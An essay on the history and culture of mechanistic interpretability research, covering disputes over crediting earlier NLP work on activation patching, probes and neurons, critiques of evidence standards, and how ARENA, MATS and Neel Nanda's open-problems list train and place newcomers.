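The clearest mistake about credit concerns activation patching. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues used it in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) to find the parts of GPT-2 that carry gender bias. In their example, after "The nurse said that", the model gives "she" a probability of about 22% and "he" about 3%. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes these to about 2% for "she" and 32% for "he". To measure how much of this change passes through one neuron, they kept the sentence about the nurse but set the neuron to its value in the sentence about the man. If "he" then becomes more likely relative to "she", the neuron carries part of the effect. They found a small share of the model's components carried much of the effect.

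In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020), Geiger, Richardson and Potts intervened on the internal values of BERT, a Google language model, to test whether it followed a particular algorithm for negation. Dancing entails moving, but *not moving* entails *not dancing*, so a program can work out how two words are related and reverse that relation if the sentence contains "not". They had trained BERT on such sentences, and their interventions suggested that it used this algorithm on large subsets of the examples.

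Nanda's guide instead credited patching to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Meng, Bau and colleagues. They gave a larger GPT-2 a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the building's name, so that the model would probably no longer answer "Seattle". Then they restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Their introduction credited the approach to Vig and colleagues, so anyone who read it could have found the 2020 paper. Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel co-wrote both papers. A survey, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), had also explained the 2020 method before Meng's group published.

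Some of the newcomers did find the earlier work. A month before Nanda's guide appeared, Wang, Variengien and colleagues published *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Redwood Research's study of a circuit in GPT-2. The circuit supplies the name "Mary" when a sentence mentions Mary and John and then breaks off just as John is giving someone a drink. To find it, they developed path patching, which changes an attention head's output only along chosen routes to later parts of the model, and they described this as a generalization of Vig and colleagues' method. So one of the newer community's best-known teams was extending the older work within a year of Anthropic's first article on language models. Nanda's guide credited the wrong paper, which may have led beginners to miss two years of related research. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out the mistake in a footnote but don't name any project that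 lost time because of it.

### Probes

Probing research had already gone through a crisis by 2019. Researchers had trained probes to predict parts of speech, sentence length and many other properties from models' internal values, and had often taken a probe's accuracy as a sign of what the model had learned. Then some of them tried the same probes on random embeddings, which contain nothing learned. Without careful experimental design, many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained models.

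John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a remedy in 2019 called a control task. The researcher assigns labels to words at random and trains the same kind of probe to predict them. If the probe does well, it can memorize labels, so its success on the real task is weak evidence about the model. Vig and colleagues favored causal methods partly because it is hard to separate what the probe has learned from what the model has learned. Geiger and colleagues ran control probes on BERT and still judged their probing results inconclusive without interventions. By 2020, NLP researchers had a baseline for probes and a better experiment, intervention, to run after them.

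The logit lens, a related method introduced in a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, reads a model's intermediate values as if they were its final output. Saphra and Wiegreffe group it with probes and note that, like them, it has been criticized for giving a largely incomplete causal explanation. In late 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues presented a way to tell from a model's activations, without labeled examples, whether it represents a statement as true. Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, objected that they called their tool a probe but did not engage with the probing literature, although other researchers had already trained probes without human labels.

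Andreas joked in 2023 that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Belinkov criticized a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on reading and controlling models through their internal representations. He called the work important but said it ignored a large body of research from the previous five years, including direct precedents and improved baselines.

Those baselines make probing the most plausible case of harm. If a new method is compared with a weaker baseline than the literature offers, its advantage looks too large and someone has to repeat the comparison. However, the critics made these points in short social media posts and gave no corrected figures. The problem with random networks is better evidence of lost time. BlackboxNLP's organizers were still citing it when they planned their 2026 track, and probing researchers had run into much the same problem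 eight years earlier. This counts against both communities, since BlackboxNLP's contributors had not made the check routine either.

### Attention maps and single neurons

The danger of relying on attention maps alone was well known before Anthropic's team wrote about induction heads. An attention map shows how strongly a head draws on each word, but this does not necessarily explain the model's answer. In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*, and Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied with *Attention is not not Explanation*. Other researchers used causal tests to check whether particular heads track syntax.

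The newcomers' best work took account of this earlier research. Wang and colleagues cited Jain and Wallace as a warning that explanations can mislead. They found heads near the end of the network that attended to "Mary" and suspected that these heads copied whatever name they attended to. To test this, they calculated what each head would output if it attended perfectly to a given name. The name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also tested whether the circuit could do the task as well as the full model, whether it left out any parts that mattered, and whether it included any that didn't, and they reported that it failed the hardest tests. Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that the newer community backs up its claims about attention with causal evidence more often than earlier work did. There is no sign that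 the newcomers lost time on this method, and they seem to have improved the standard of evidence.

Studies of single neurons are harder to judge. From 2017 onwards, researchers found individual neurons in language models that seemed to track sentiment, syntax or bias. The main weakness of this approach is that one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The newer community knew about this problem, because *Zoom In*, the opening article of the Circuits thread, gave one of the early descriptions of it in 2020.

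Casper complains that the field gave an old problem a new name. Machine-learning researchers had studied "entangled" representations since at least 2012 and had developed methods to disentangle them, and a 2016 paper on word vectors had already used the terms "polysemous" and "superposition". He says that *Zoom In* mentioned the entanglement literature without citing any of it, though Anthropic's later work on superposition discussed it much more thoroughly. He also criticizes a 2022 Anthropic article on making neurons in the same layer compete, because AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, had already used a form of this. When a reader doubted that having two names for one idea did any harm, Casper replied that the difference in terminology had confused and limited him, which is direct evidence of harm, but from only one person.

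Knowledge of the older warnings also spread unevenly. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that a neuron in BERT can seem to represent one concept in one set of texts and a different concept in another. Wang and colleagues cited this study in 2022. Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, pointed out that Anthropic's large sparse-autoencoder study of May 2024 did not cite it, although its method seemed prone to the same illusion. He added that peer review normally reduces such problems, and that Anthropic does not take part in it. The missing citation doesn't prove that the team was unaware of the work, but a reviewer could have asked how it had ruled out the illusion.

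### Casper's objections to the evidence

Most of Casper's 2023 critique in the *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of forum posts he discussed on the podcast AXRP (2023), was about weak evidence rather than credit. He criticized a 2017 article by Olah and colleagues on feature visualization, a technique that generates images to show what a neuron responds to. The article's pictures are clear and easy to describe, but Casper found a random selection from OpenAI's public collection much harder to interpret. A network has thousands of neurons, so someone who picks the neatest examples can tell a convincing story about almost any network. He wanted researchers to say how they had chosen their examples and to correct for the number of hypotheses they had tried.

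He had a similar worry about circuits. In 2020 Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues showed that they could get a network with random weights to perform a task by deleting some of its connections. The remaining part does the task, but nobody would say that the original network worked that way. A researcher who removes parts of a model until only a working circuit is left could likewise be wrong to conclude that the full model uses that circuit.

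Casper's broadest objection was that the field did not produce useful tools. He said researchers studied tasks so simple that a person could write a program for them, and relied on a lot of expert labor to explain even those. He wanted benchmarks that measure whether a method helps people predict a model's behavior on new inputs, control it, or replace the model with a simpler program. But he thought studies of curve detectors in an image network and of modular addition in a small transformer left little room for doubt, and he praised the ablation tests of Wang and colleagues.

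Outside review would not have fixed all of this, since the feature-visualization article appeared in *Distill*, a journal that used outside reviewers. Casper says cherry-picking is common across interpretability research and admits to choosing flattering opening figures himself. His demand for better comparisons still applied two years later, when *MIB*, a 2025 paper introducing a benchmark for locating mechanisms in language models, said that researchers often compared new methods with old ones through ad hoc evaluations.

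In May 2024 Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next sparse-autoencoder paper. When it came out, he judged that it had achieved the three things he thought likely, including proofs of concept for useful tasks, but none of the other seven, such as finding and removing a harmful behavior as effectively as rival methods could. Several readers shared his concern about missing comparisons, while others replied that it was valuable to learn whether the method worked on a large model at all.

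Casper also blamed Anthropic's presentation of its work for false beliefs outside the field. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had told the British Parliament that recent advances had solved the problem of understanding AI models. Readers answered that the firm was responsible for its own false claim and that Anthropic's researchers had been open about the limits of their work. Casper agreed that these points were basically fair but still thought unqualified statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" contributed to the misunderstanding.

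### The newcomers' side

Olah has said that he coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work from saliency maps, not from NLP research. Saliency maps highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's answer, and many of his colleagues at Google Brain distrusted them. Shortly before he left, a senior colleague told him that all interpretability was "bullshit". Olah wanted a name that would persuade such people to take a second look. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept this account and agree that the circuits approach was new in computer vision. Vision also dominated machine learning at the time. At ICML 2020, more than three times as many papers mentioned the main vision conference as mentioned any of the computational linguistics ones. This background explains the community's isolation from NLP research in 2020 much better than its isolation in 2023, when it had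 been working on language for over a year.

The newcomers also had results of their own. Earlier NLP studies had described individual attention heads with predictable behavior, while the induction-head research explained how pairs of heads work together. The newcomers also brought money, as charities linked to the effective altruism movement had given millions of dollars in grants for such research. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, reported in 2024 that when he asked people who had not yet started a PhD which area excited them most, they overwhelmingly named mechanistic interpretability. None of this shows that the newcomers took account of earlier work, but any duplicated effort has to be weighed against the growth of the field, which also benefits NLP researchers.

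Computational linguistics venues had themselves made it harder for the newcomers to take part. For several years, ACL barred authors from posting a preprint under their own names from a month before the submission deadline until the decision. This was a serious drawback for people used to sharing results immediately. Michael Saxon, an NLP researcher, complained in 2023 that such policies drove junior researchers away by limiting how they could publicize their work, and he blamed the policies for the neglect of ACL's literature.

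ACL has since dropped the rule, but attendance didn't recover at once. In slides for a November 2024 talk at BlackboxNLP, Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote that members of the newer community "rarely attend" the computational linguistics conferences or BlackboxNLP, despite outreach. Belinkov had publicly invited them to submit, and the 2023 workshop had held a panel on the divide. The preprint rule was probably only part of the reason they stayed away. They also preferred general machine-learning conferences and workshops they had founded.

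### How far the divide had closed by 2026

People from the two communities now work together regularly. Atticus Geiger, who led the 2020 study of negation, helped organize the 2024 ICML workshop with Nanda. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, by Syed, Rager and Conmy, brought work from the newer community to BlackboxNLP the same year. It uses gradients to estimate what activation patching would show for every connection in a model, with only two forward passes and one backward pass through the network. Gradients are also the basis of many saliency maps, which Olah wanted to get away from when he coined the field's name four years earlier.

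The theory has also converged. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) use one mathematical language to describe methods from both traditions, including activation patching, the mediation analysis of Vig and colleagues, sparse autoencoders and steering. In August 2025 Anthropic and Goodfire, an interpretability company, invited academic and industry researchers to a joint meeting on the next five years of the field. Christopher Potts, who co-wrote the negation study, wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* for the meeting.

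There is also some evidence that methods have mixed, although it is ambiguous. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on how language models handle syntax, covers 140 papers that it classes as mechanistic. The two most common approaches are probing and tests of behavior, both long established in NLP. But syntax is a traditional NLP topic, so many of the papers may come from the older community. The result could therefore mean that the word "mechanistic" has spread, rather than that newcomers have changed how they work. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka likewise observe that researchers now often classify probing as a mechanistic method, though it existed long before the term.

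The best sign of reconciliation is a November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, in which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "previously scattered research communities increasingly converged under this term". The group includes safety researchers and established NLP researchers, among them Saphra, who had described a "critical divide" two years earlier. The survey begins the field's history decades before the Circuits thread, with work such as Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 research on how networks represent concepts, and devotes a section to control tasks for probes. Beginners who start with it will find the literature that Nanda's 2022 guide left out.

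Such a survey is written by the people most willing to cooperate, so it may overstate how much everyone else does. The two communities still run separate workshops, and much of the literature still has not been formally reviewed. In their overview of methods, Barez and colleagues print citations of formally published work in orange and those of research without peer review in green.

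## How training programs choose, teach and place newcomers

Newcomers to mechanistic interpretability can follow a fairly standard route. They study on their own for a few weeks, often take the ARENA course, and then apply for a MATS fellowship by submitting a short research project. They do the fellowship under a mentor, finish the work during an extension and, if they are lucky, get a job. Nobody has to take every step, and some people take them in a different order. Of the 26 people who finished ARENA in June 2026, eight already had work or research experience in AI safety when they arrived. Most of the available figures come from the programs' surveys of their own participants.

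### Self-study and ARENA

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, published a guide for newcomers in September 2025. He advises spending at most a month on the basics, which include writing a small transformer from scratch and practicing activation patching, probes and SAEs on a model such as GPT-2 Small. He recommends ARENA's tutorials for the coding exercises and warns against reading papers for months before writing any code. He then suggests two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each. After that, he advises working in sprints of one or two weeks and dropping the project at the end of each sprint unless it is going very well.

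ARENA teaches this material in person at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office for AI safety researchers. ARENA 8.0, which ran from May 25 to June 26, 2026, received 571 applications, up from about 370 for the January course. Staff used a coding test and interviews to look for technical ability, especially in Python, and for people likely to go into AI safety instead of general AI development. ARENA gives the number of offers as 30 in one place and 35 in another. The higher figure fits better, since eight people could not come and 27 started. That is about one for every 21 applicants. ARENA says it is not a true entry-level program. One person left partway through, and 12 of the 26 who finished held a doctorate or were working toward one.

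Interpretability takes up one of the five weeks. The others cover neural network basics (optional), reinforcement learning, evaluations of language models, and a final project. In the interpretability week, participants build a GPT-style model and replicate results from well-known papers. They learn to use TransformerLens, a software library for looking inside models, and study induction heads, superposition, probes, SAEs and the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2. They also practice changing a model's activations while it generates text. For this course, ARENA added attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a single prompt, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. More participants chose this week as their favorite than any other, though some said they or others got only about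 halfway through the material.

On average, participants rated their competence in mechanistic interpretability at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 6.4 after it, though another passage in the same report gives the second figure as 6.3. Their confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.3 to 7.9.

These ratings show that people left feeling more capable, which matters if lack of confidence had been holding them back, but not how much they learned, because nobody graded their work. A person's standards can also change over five weeks. Participants may give themselves a lower mark for the same knowledge once they discover how much there is to know, or a higher one because they want to believe that a month of hard work paid off. ARENA tried to check for this by asking participants afterwards whether their first ratings had been accurate, though this check also relied on self-assessment.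 Most thought their ratings had been accurate, a significant minority said they had underestimated themselves, and two thought they had overestimated.

Without a comparison group, ARENA can't know what similar people would have learned in the same five weeks at home. It asked participants to guess how long they would have needed to learn the material on their own. The average guess was 2.4 weeks for the interpretability material and 9.6 weeks for the whole course. One participant said the main benefit was not speed but "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". If that is common, many people would never have finished the material alone, and the guesses understate ARENA's value.

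Comparing courses also gives only weak evidence. According to ARENA, the January group also began at 3.7 but finished at 7.0. The groups had only 29 and 26 people, and the difference could come from the teaching, the participants or the way they used the scale. ARENA could run a better test without much difficulty. It already gives applicants a coding test, so it could also give a graded interpretability exercise to participants at the end of the course and to applicants who had narrowly missed a place.

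### Getting into MATS

MATS has grown quickly. Its first four programs, through the summer of 2023, had about 157 participants in total, an estimate based on the response rate in a later alumni survey. The fifth, in the winter of 2023–24, accepted 63 of 429 applicants. The early 2025 cohort had about 80 fellows and 40 mentors. By the start of 2026, MATS counted 446 fellows over four years and more than 100 mentors. During 2026 it moved to three cohorts a year and scheduled its first autumn program for September 28 to December 4.

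Interpretability was the subject of 52% of the presentations that MATS fellows gave at the end of winter 2023–24. This worried the organizers because they had roughly 60 fellows in a field they estimated at 500 technical researchers, so their choice of mentors could change what the whole field worked on. For early 2025, MATS deliberately reduced the share of interpretability and took on more work on evaluations and on the oversight and control of AI systems.

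Mentors at MATS used to do most of the selection themselves, and in the winter of 2023–24 their acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. The process is now more centralized. For the program starting in January 2027, MATS asked applicants to submit written answers and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who advanced in the experimental research track then took one or two standard assessments of research judgment and technical skill, including three to five hours of coding. Mentors interview the remaining candidates or set them tasks, and a matching process combines both sides' preferences.

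There is little public evidence on whether such tests pick the right people. In the winter of 2023–24, 40% of accepted fellows had a perfect score on a general programming test, compared with 15% of applicants. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of five cohorts, reports that scores on this test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. The analysis is unsigned, names no organization and does not appear on MATS's own site, so it deserves little weight. Even if the figures are right, the test could still be useful, because most low scorers never got in and a test looks less informative among people who have already passed it.

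Nanda selects applicants for his own MATS group separately, based on trial projects. For the round that opened in the summer of 2025, he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, and they could take another two hours to write a summary. He suggested problems, as he had earlier in his list of 200 open problems for newcomers. His ideal applicant states a hypothesis, gathers evidence for and against it and teaches him something new. Applicants could use language models for coding and writing, but he said he would reject documents that read like careless AI output.

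About 32 people then join a paid online program that lasts five weeks. They spend the first three weeks part-time on study, talks and very small projects, and the last two full-time on a research sprint in pairs. Nanda then selects about eight people, based largely on the sprint, to continue for 12 weeks in person. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) describes a trial of the same length and size. Two years earlier, 30 people started the trial and 10 continued.

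This is closer to the actual job than a coding test, and it can also help people who don't get through. In one 2025 round, five of them found other MATS mentors through it, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. Arthur Conmy, a former fellow of Nanda's who now works for him, also mentors for MATS and interviews people from the sprint whom Nanda cannot take, according to MATS's *Arthur Conmy* page. But Nanda concedes that some applicants find the competition very stressful, that people with full-time jobs may struggle to make time, and that most events happen at bad hours for anyone in Asia.

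By August 2025 Nanda had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers. He also counted 15 papers at top conferences. MATS's *Neel Nanda* page now gives a figure of about 60 fellows. Five of the eight in his mid-2025 group had minimal mechanistic interpretability experience when they started. He says that his typical fellow publishes at least one paper at a leading machine-learning venue as joint first author. This is good evidence that a talented person with close supervision can do publishable interpretability research within months of entering the field. It is much weaker evidence about newcomers in general, because those eight had already outperformed the other applicants in a written application and a five-week contest.

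### What Nanda teaches about evidence

In his 2025 guide, Nanda tells newcomers to treat every result as false until they have tried hard to disprove it, and to be most suspicious of exciting ones. Before testing a hypothesis, they should spend five minutes listing ways it could be wrong and turn the list into experiments. He wants them to record which predictions they made before seeing the data, and to include randomly chosen examples alongside the best ones. Casper asked for much the same two years earlier when he criticized the field for cherry-picking. Nanda also recommends that newcomers rewrite the code for their key experiments by hand before publishing if a language model wrote most of it.

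Nanda says that a new method has to beat whatever people would otherwise use, not just get decent results. A researcher who steers a model by changing its activations, for example, should check that rewriting the prompt doesn't work just as well. The researcher should tune the older method as carefully as the new one, then remove each part of the new method in turn to see whether it matters. His example is RMU, a technique for making a model lose dangerous knowledge. Its inventors thought it worked by pushing the model's activations in a meaningful direction. Later researchers found that a random direction worked equally well, because the push was large enough to break the model.

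His advice on choosing problems depends on experience. Learning to come up with good research ideas takes months or years, so he suggests that beginners borrow them, for example by repeating and extending a known result such as the refusal study by Arditi and colleagues. He advises people with more experience to avoid fads, including the search for yet another circuit, minor improvements to SAEs, and some of his own past interests, such as small models trained on arithmetic. He prefers work that tests interpretability against simpler methods on a practical task. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he said that his team now chooses problems using proxy tasks, which are measurable tests on today's models that stand in for a larger safety problem.

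Nanda also teaches skepticism through disputed papers. One section of his mid-2024 reading list, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, pairs influential studies with follow-up research that found flaws in them. For instance, Meng and colleagues edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Other researchers then found that mentioning the Louvre could make the edited model say that Barack Obama was born in Rome. According to Nanda, the edit added a new fact so strong that it drowned out everything else, rather than replacing the old one.

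Another pair concerns a model trained on the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues found that linear probes could not read the position of the pieces from the model's activations, although more complex probes could. Nanda showed that linear probes worked well when trained to classify pieces as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher tested for the wrong property.

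But Nanda also tells readers of the list to skip most of the supporting evidence in the induction-head study, which he thinks "goes way overboard on rigour". He is also uninterested in the completeness tests by Wang and colleagues, although those tests helped to show where their circuit fell short. He gives this advice because the list is for people with little time. Still, a newcomer who follows it closely may learn the famous results without learning how well the evidence supports them.

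Nanda also says that he ignores the academic custom of citing whoever did something first, and that he strongly favors recent work. The section on activation patching gives five names for the technique, including "causal mediation analysis", but omits the 2020 study by Vig and colleagues that used it under that name. A reader could find the older literature by searching for the other names, which was harder with his 2022 guide. In the 2025 guide, he tells newcomers to search the literature with a language model before they start a project, because researchers in the field so often repeat earlier work.

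Such material goes out of date quickly. In a later review of the reading list, Nanda wrote that it had taken him five to ten hours and had probably helped many newcomers, but that it "direly needs an update". In the list, he had called SAEs one of the field's most promising tools. About a year later, he was warning people away from routine work on them.

### Extensions, publications and jobs

Ten weeks with a mentor is rarely enough to finish a paper. Fellows who stayed on after the winter of 2023–24 told MATS that they had only just built momentum when the main program ended and were far from publishable results. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 who applied for a four-month extension. It now funds extensions of six to twelve months, and about three-quarters of fellows continue, a larger share than before.

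About 75% of the 2024 extension fellows published a paper, a forum post or code. MATS also reports that 57% had a peer-reviewed paper, but its summary gives this as a share of those who published (about 15 people), while a later section gives it as a share of the whole group (about 21). At the end of the main program, mentors had judged that 77% of the fellows they evaluated could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year. Either reading of the 57% falls short of that, but the comparison is rough because MATS took its count after about nine months and the extension fellows were only part of the original cohort.

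Forum posts made up much of the earlier output from MATS. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, which the forum user utilistrutil posted in October 2024, covers 72 people from the first four programs. Of these, 68% had published alignment research during or since MATS, most commonly as a LessWrong post. When asked whether their publication would have happened without MATS, 78% answered that it "possibly" or "probably" would not have. An answer of "possibly" is weak evidence that MATS made the difference, and only 8% said that MATS had made the quality much higher. Fewer than half of the alumni filled in the survey, and those with good news may have been more willing to reply.

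The job figures for the 2024 extension come from even fewer people, the 18 of 36 who responded to MATS about five months after the program. Of these, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some related work. A third were independent researchers, which often means living on short grants, and 22% were doing a PhD. MATS reports that about 17% were at established organizations and only 6% at technical safety organizations. One person had co-founded Decode Research, and three had no job. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone with that plan succeeding.

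Later figures look better. At the start of 2026, MATS said that about 80% of all its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and about 10% had co-founded a startup in the area. In the autumn it put the share working in the field at 75% for people who had taken part before 2026. It did not explain with either figure what counts as such work or how many alumni it had reached. Nanda's former fellows have done well compared with the 2024 group. By August 2025, seven were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies and two led research teams at the British government's AI Security Institute.

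None of these figures shows what the same people would have done without a fellowship. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows this at the start of the program, 24% said they would most likely have researched alignment on their own, 13% said they would have done so with another mentor, and 21% expected to work at a technology company on something else. So more than a third expected that they would have done alignment research without the program, though under different conditions.

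At the end of ARENA's 2026 summer course, six participants had full-time AI safety jobs due to start within four months, but all six had secured them before the course began. Another six were in the middle of hiring processes, two of which had started because the participants were at ARENA. These two are the clearest sign that the course affected employment, although five weeks is too short a period to judge by.

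### The dispute over short research training

Supporters' best argument for training programs is speed. Nanda estimates that a PhD would take his readers four to six years, and he thinks many of them would learn more in a company's research group. He has no PhD and admits he is biased. He also grants that a PhD offers unusual freedom to study a niche topic and to learn to set one's own direction. Doing a training program doesn't rule out a PhD, and several of the 2024 fellows went on to one after MATS.

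The programs also introduce people to researchers they would otherwise struggle to meet. In utilistrutil's survey, 63% of MATS alumni had met a research collaborator through the program. For its next program, MATS offers $19,200 for living expenses, free housing and $24,000 for computing, which makes a fellowship possible for people without savings. Access is still uneven. ARENA wants applicants who already know something about the subject, so it advertises mainly through a careers site, AI safety channels and its own mailing list. This helps it find committed people but makes it harder to reach a linguist or statistician who has never read AI safety forums.

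Fellows value mentoring most, and 38% named it the most valuable element of MATS in the winter of 2023–24. The median fellow reported spending two hours a week with a mentor, and the average was three. Nanda meets each pair for 90 minutes a week. He says a mentor's main job is to provide judgment, for example by spotting a flaw in an experiment or telling a pair to give up on a dead end. He adds that a mentor can apply in minutes judgment that took years to acquire.

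Critics reply that too few people have that judgment. At MATS, though, places were scarcer than volunteers to mentor. For the cohort of early 2025, it expected to have 80 places, and 87 would-be mentors wanted 223 fellows between them. But volunteers are not necessarily good supervisors, and 95% of the mentors in the winter of 2023–24 said that one more fellow would have taken time from their own projects. Programs also draw on the same mentors. That winter Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, ran the Astra Fellowship and a program for visiting researchers at the same time as MATS, and some MATS mentors said that they would otherwise have mentored elsewhere.

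The complaint about short projects is well supported, since the fellows made it themselves. Extensions are a reasonable solution for fellows who get them, and roughly 80% of recent applicants did, according to MATS's *Summer 2026* page. But fellows still have an incentive to choose a problem that will give a presentable result in ten weeks. That schedule is poorly suited to a study that requires a new dataset or a careful comparison of several methods on several models.

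Pressure to publish makes this worse. At the end of winter 2023–24, more than 60% of MATS fellows saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment. The 2024 extension began on April 1, and the deadlines for NeurIPS and the first ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop followed on May 22 and May 29. MATS called such deadlines important milestones and planned to help fellows arrange their work around them. In response, Nanda tells newcomers that a well-analyzed negative result is much better than a weak positive one, and that he thinks less of people who oversell their findings. His advice may persuade people who want to work for him, but other employers and grant-makers may care more about the number of papers, and fellowships for replicating earlier results are still a new idea. Nobody appears to have directly compared the reliability of papers from these programs with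 that of papers by PhD students.

The last objection is that the programs train people to think alike. The programs are closely linked. Nanda recommends ARENA's tutorials to people who may later apply to him. Callum McDougall, who founded ARENA and writes much of its teaching material, co-wrote a paper in Nanda's MATS group and now works at Google DeepMind. All three guest speakers in ARENA's interpretability week in January 2026, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda, came from DeepMind's interpretability team, as did two of the three in the summer. Someone can therefore learn the techniques, choose a problem and find a supervisor within one small circle, which could help enthusiasms like the one for SAEs spread. But people in this circle don't always share what they know. During the 2024 extension, some new fellows were building on a former fellow's research before anyone put them in touch with that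 fellow.

People who trained on the same software and experiments can check one another's work more easily. MATS mentors disagree about what the field is for. Nanda has grown pessimistic since 2024 about fully reverse-engineering a network, while MATS's *Lee Sharkey* page describes a group that focuses on better methods for doing so. Newcomers can also learn the subject elsewhere. The *Course description* for CS221M, taught in the spring of 2026, includes a class on causal mediation analysis, the older name that Nanda's reading list mentions only in passing. Nanda gave a guest lecture in the course, as did Naomi Saphra, who had criticized the community for neglecting that older research.

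## What lists of open problems did to the choice of research

Newcomers who had learned the basic techniques still needed problems to work on. Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of forum posts that he began in December 2022, gave them a long list. He wrote it mainly for people new to the field, and said he had concentrated on concrete problems where he thought progress would be easiest.

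### Nanda's 200 problems

Nine of the posts each cover one area of research, explaining why Nanda thinks it matters, giving practical tips and ending with a list of problems graded by difficulty. He guessed that a beginner with some preparation could finish an A problem in a few days to two weeks. B problems would take at least several weeks, and a C problem could fill a two- or three-month internship. D problems were ambitious ideas that still needed a plan. He also starred the problems that excited him most, and said the stars reflected only his own taste.

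In *Spreadsheet for 200 concrete problems in interpretability* (March 2023), a reader named Jay Bailey announced a public table of the problems. He wanted to help people browse the problems quickly, avoid duplicating work and find collaborators. People can claim a problem by entering their name and the date in one column, and another column is for finished work. Another reader then made a filterable version on the website Coda. It has 339 entries instead of 200, and several are variations on one question.

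| Area | Entries | Graded A | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy language models (one to four layers) | 23 | 3 | Explain one neuron in a one-layer model |
| Circuits in real language models | 38 | 5 | Find out how GPT-2 Small completes acronyms |
| Algorithmic tasks | 33 | 9 | Explain how a small model sorts a list |
| Superposition | 45 | 6 | Build a network that cannot be split into parts |
| Training dynamics | 38 | 6 | Check whether neurons form suddenly during training |
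| Techniques and tools | 59 | 10 | Find cases where activation patching fails |
| Image models | 18 | 0 | Write a curve detector by hand |
| Reinforcement learning | 22 | 0 | Interpret a model that plays Pong |
| Features in language models | 63 | 25 | Find neurons that separate the two meanings of "bat" |

About 69% of the entries have a grade of A or B, which Nanda considered suitable for beginners. This share is approximate because the Coda version gives a single grade even where he had given a range.

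His general advice was to start early and expect to get stuck. He thought some newcomers wrongly believed they had to master the field before trying any research, while others took every setback as proof that they weren't cut out for it. He considered a failed project a success if the newcomer learned something from it. He suggested asking junior researchers, such as PhD students, for help because they were more likely to have time.

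### Sorting a list as a first project

Entry 3.1 is an A problem about sorting lists of a fixed length. The model reads a sequence such as START 4 6 2 9 MID and has to continue it with 2 4 6 9. A beginner can generate as many examples as needed and always knows the right answer.

Nanda recommends using the smallest model that can do the task and checking that the next smallest can't. Here, the next smallest is a model with no attention layer. Its prediction depends only on the latest number, so after writing 2 it can predict a likely next number but can't take into account that the list contains a 4.

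He also tells beginners to think about how they would do the task themselves using a transformer's parts. One possibility is that, after the model writes 2, an attention head attends to the numbers in the original list larger than 2, most strongly to the closest one, and copies that one. The beginner can check the attention map for this pattern, then change the 4 in the original list to a 5. If the explanation is right, the head's attention should move to the 5 and the model should write 5 next. A harder test is to replace the head's learned attention with the proposed rule and measure how much accuracy the model loses.

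Bagiński and Kolly, who gave their career stage as "Beginner", worked on this problem at a hackathon and wrote up the results in *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists*. They trained a one-layer model without the usual neuron layers and found much the same rule. According to their project summary, the pattern was clearest with a single attention head, and models with more heads learned more complex algorithms. Based on three ratings, the project ranked third for mechanistic interpretability, 12th for generality and 13th for relevance to safety. One judge wanted the work extended to large language models.

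The task later proved useful for studying how models learn. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) followed a one-layer model through training and found that its attention heads could come to handle separate parts of the number range, which is simpler than several heads handling overlapping ranges. This division appeared with or without weight decay, a common training technique that researchers have suspected of causing such simplification.

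### How many problems people took up

In July 2023 a play-money forecasting market, *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023), invited bets on the share of problems that would have listed work by the start of 2025, whether or not they were solved. Only 12 problems had listed work when the market opened, and the forecast was 23%.

By September 2025, 15 to 17 of the 94 entries in the first three areas of Bailey's original table, *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, listed some work. That is at most 18%, and the exact count depends on how one reads two unclear cells. Some of the links lead only to related research or a partial solution, and two entries cite the same explanation of how a transformer adds numbers.

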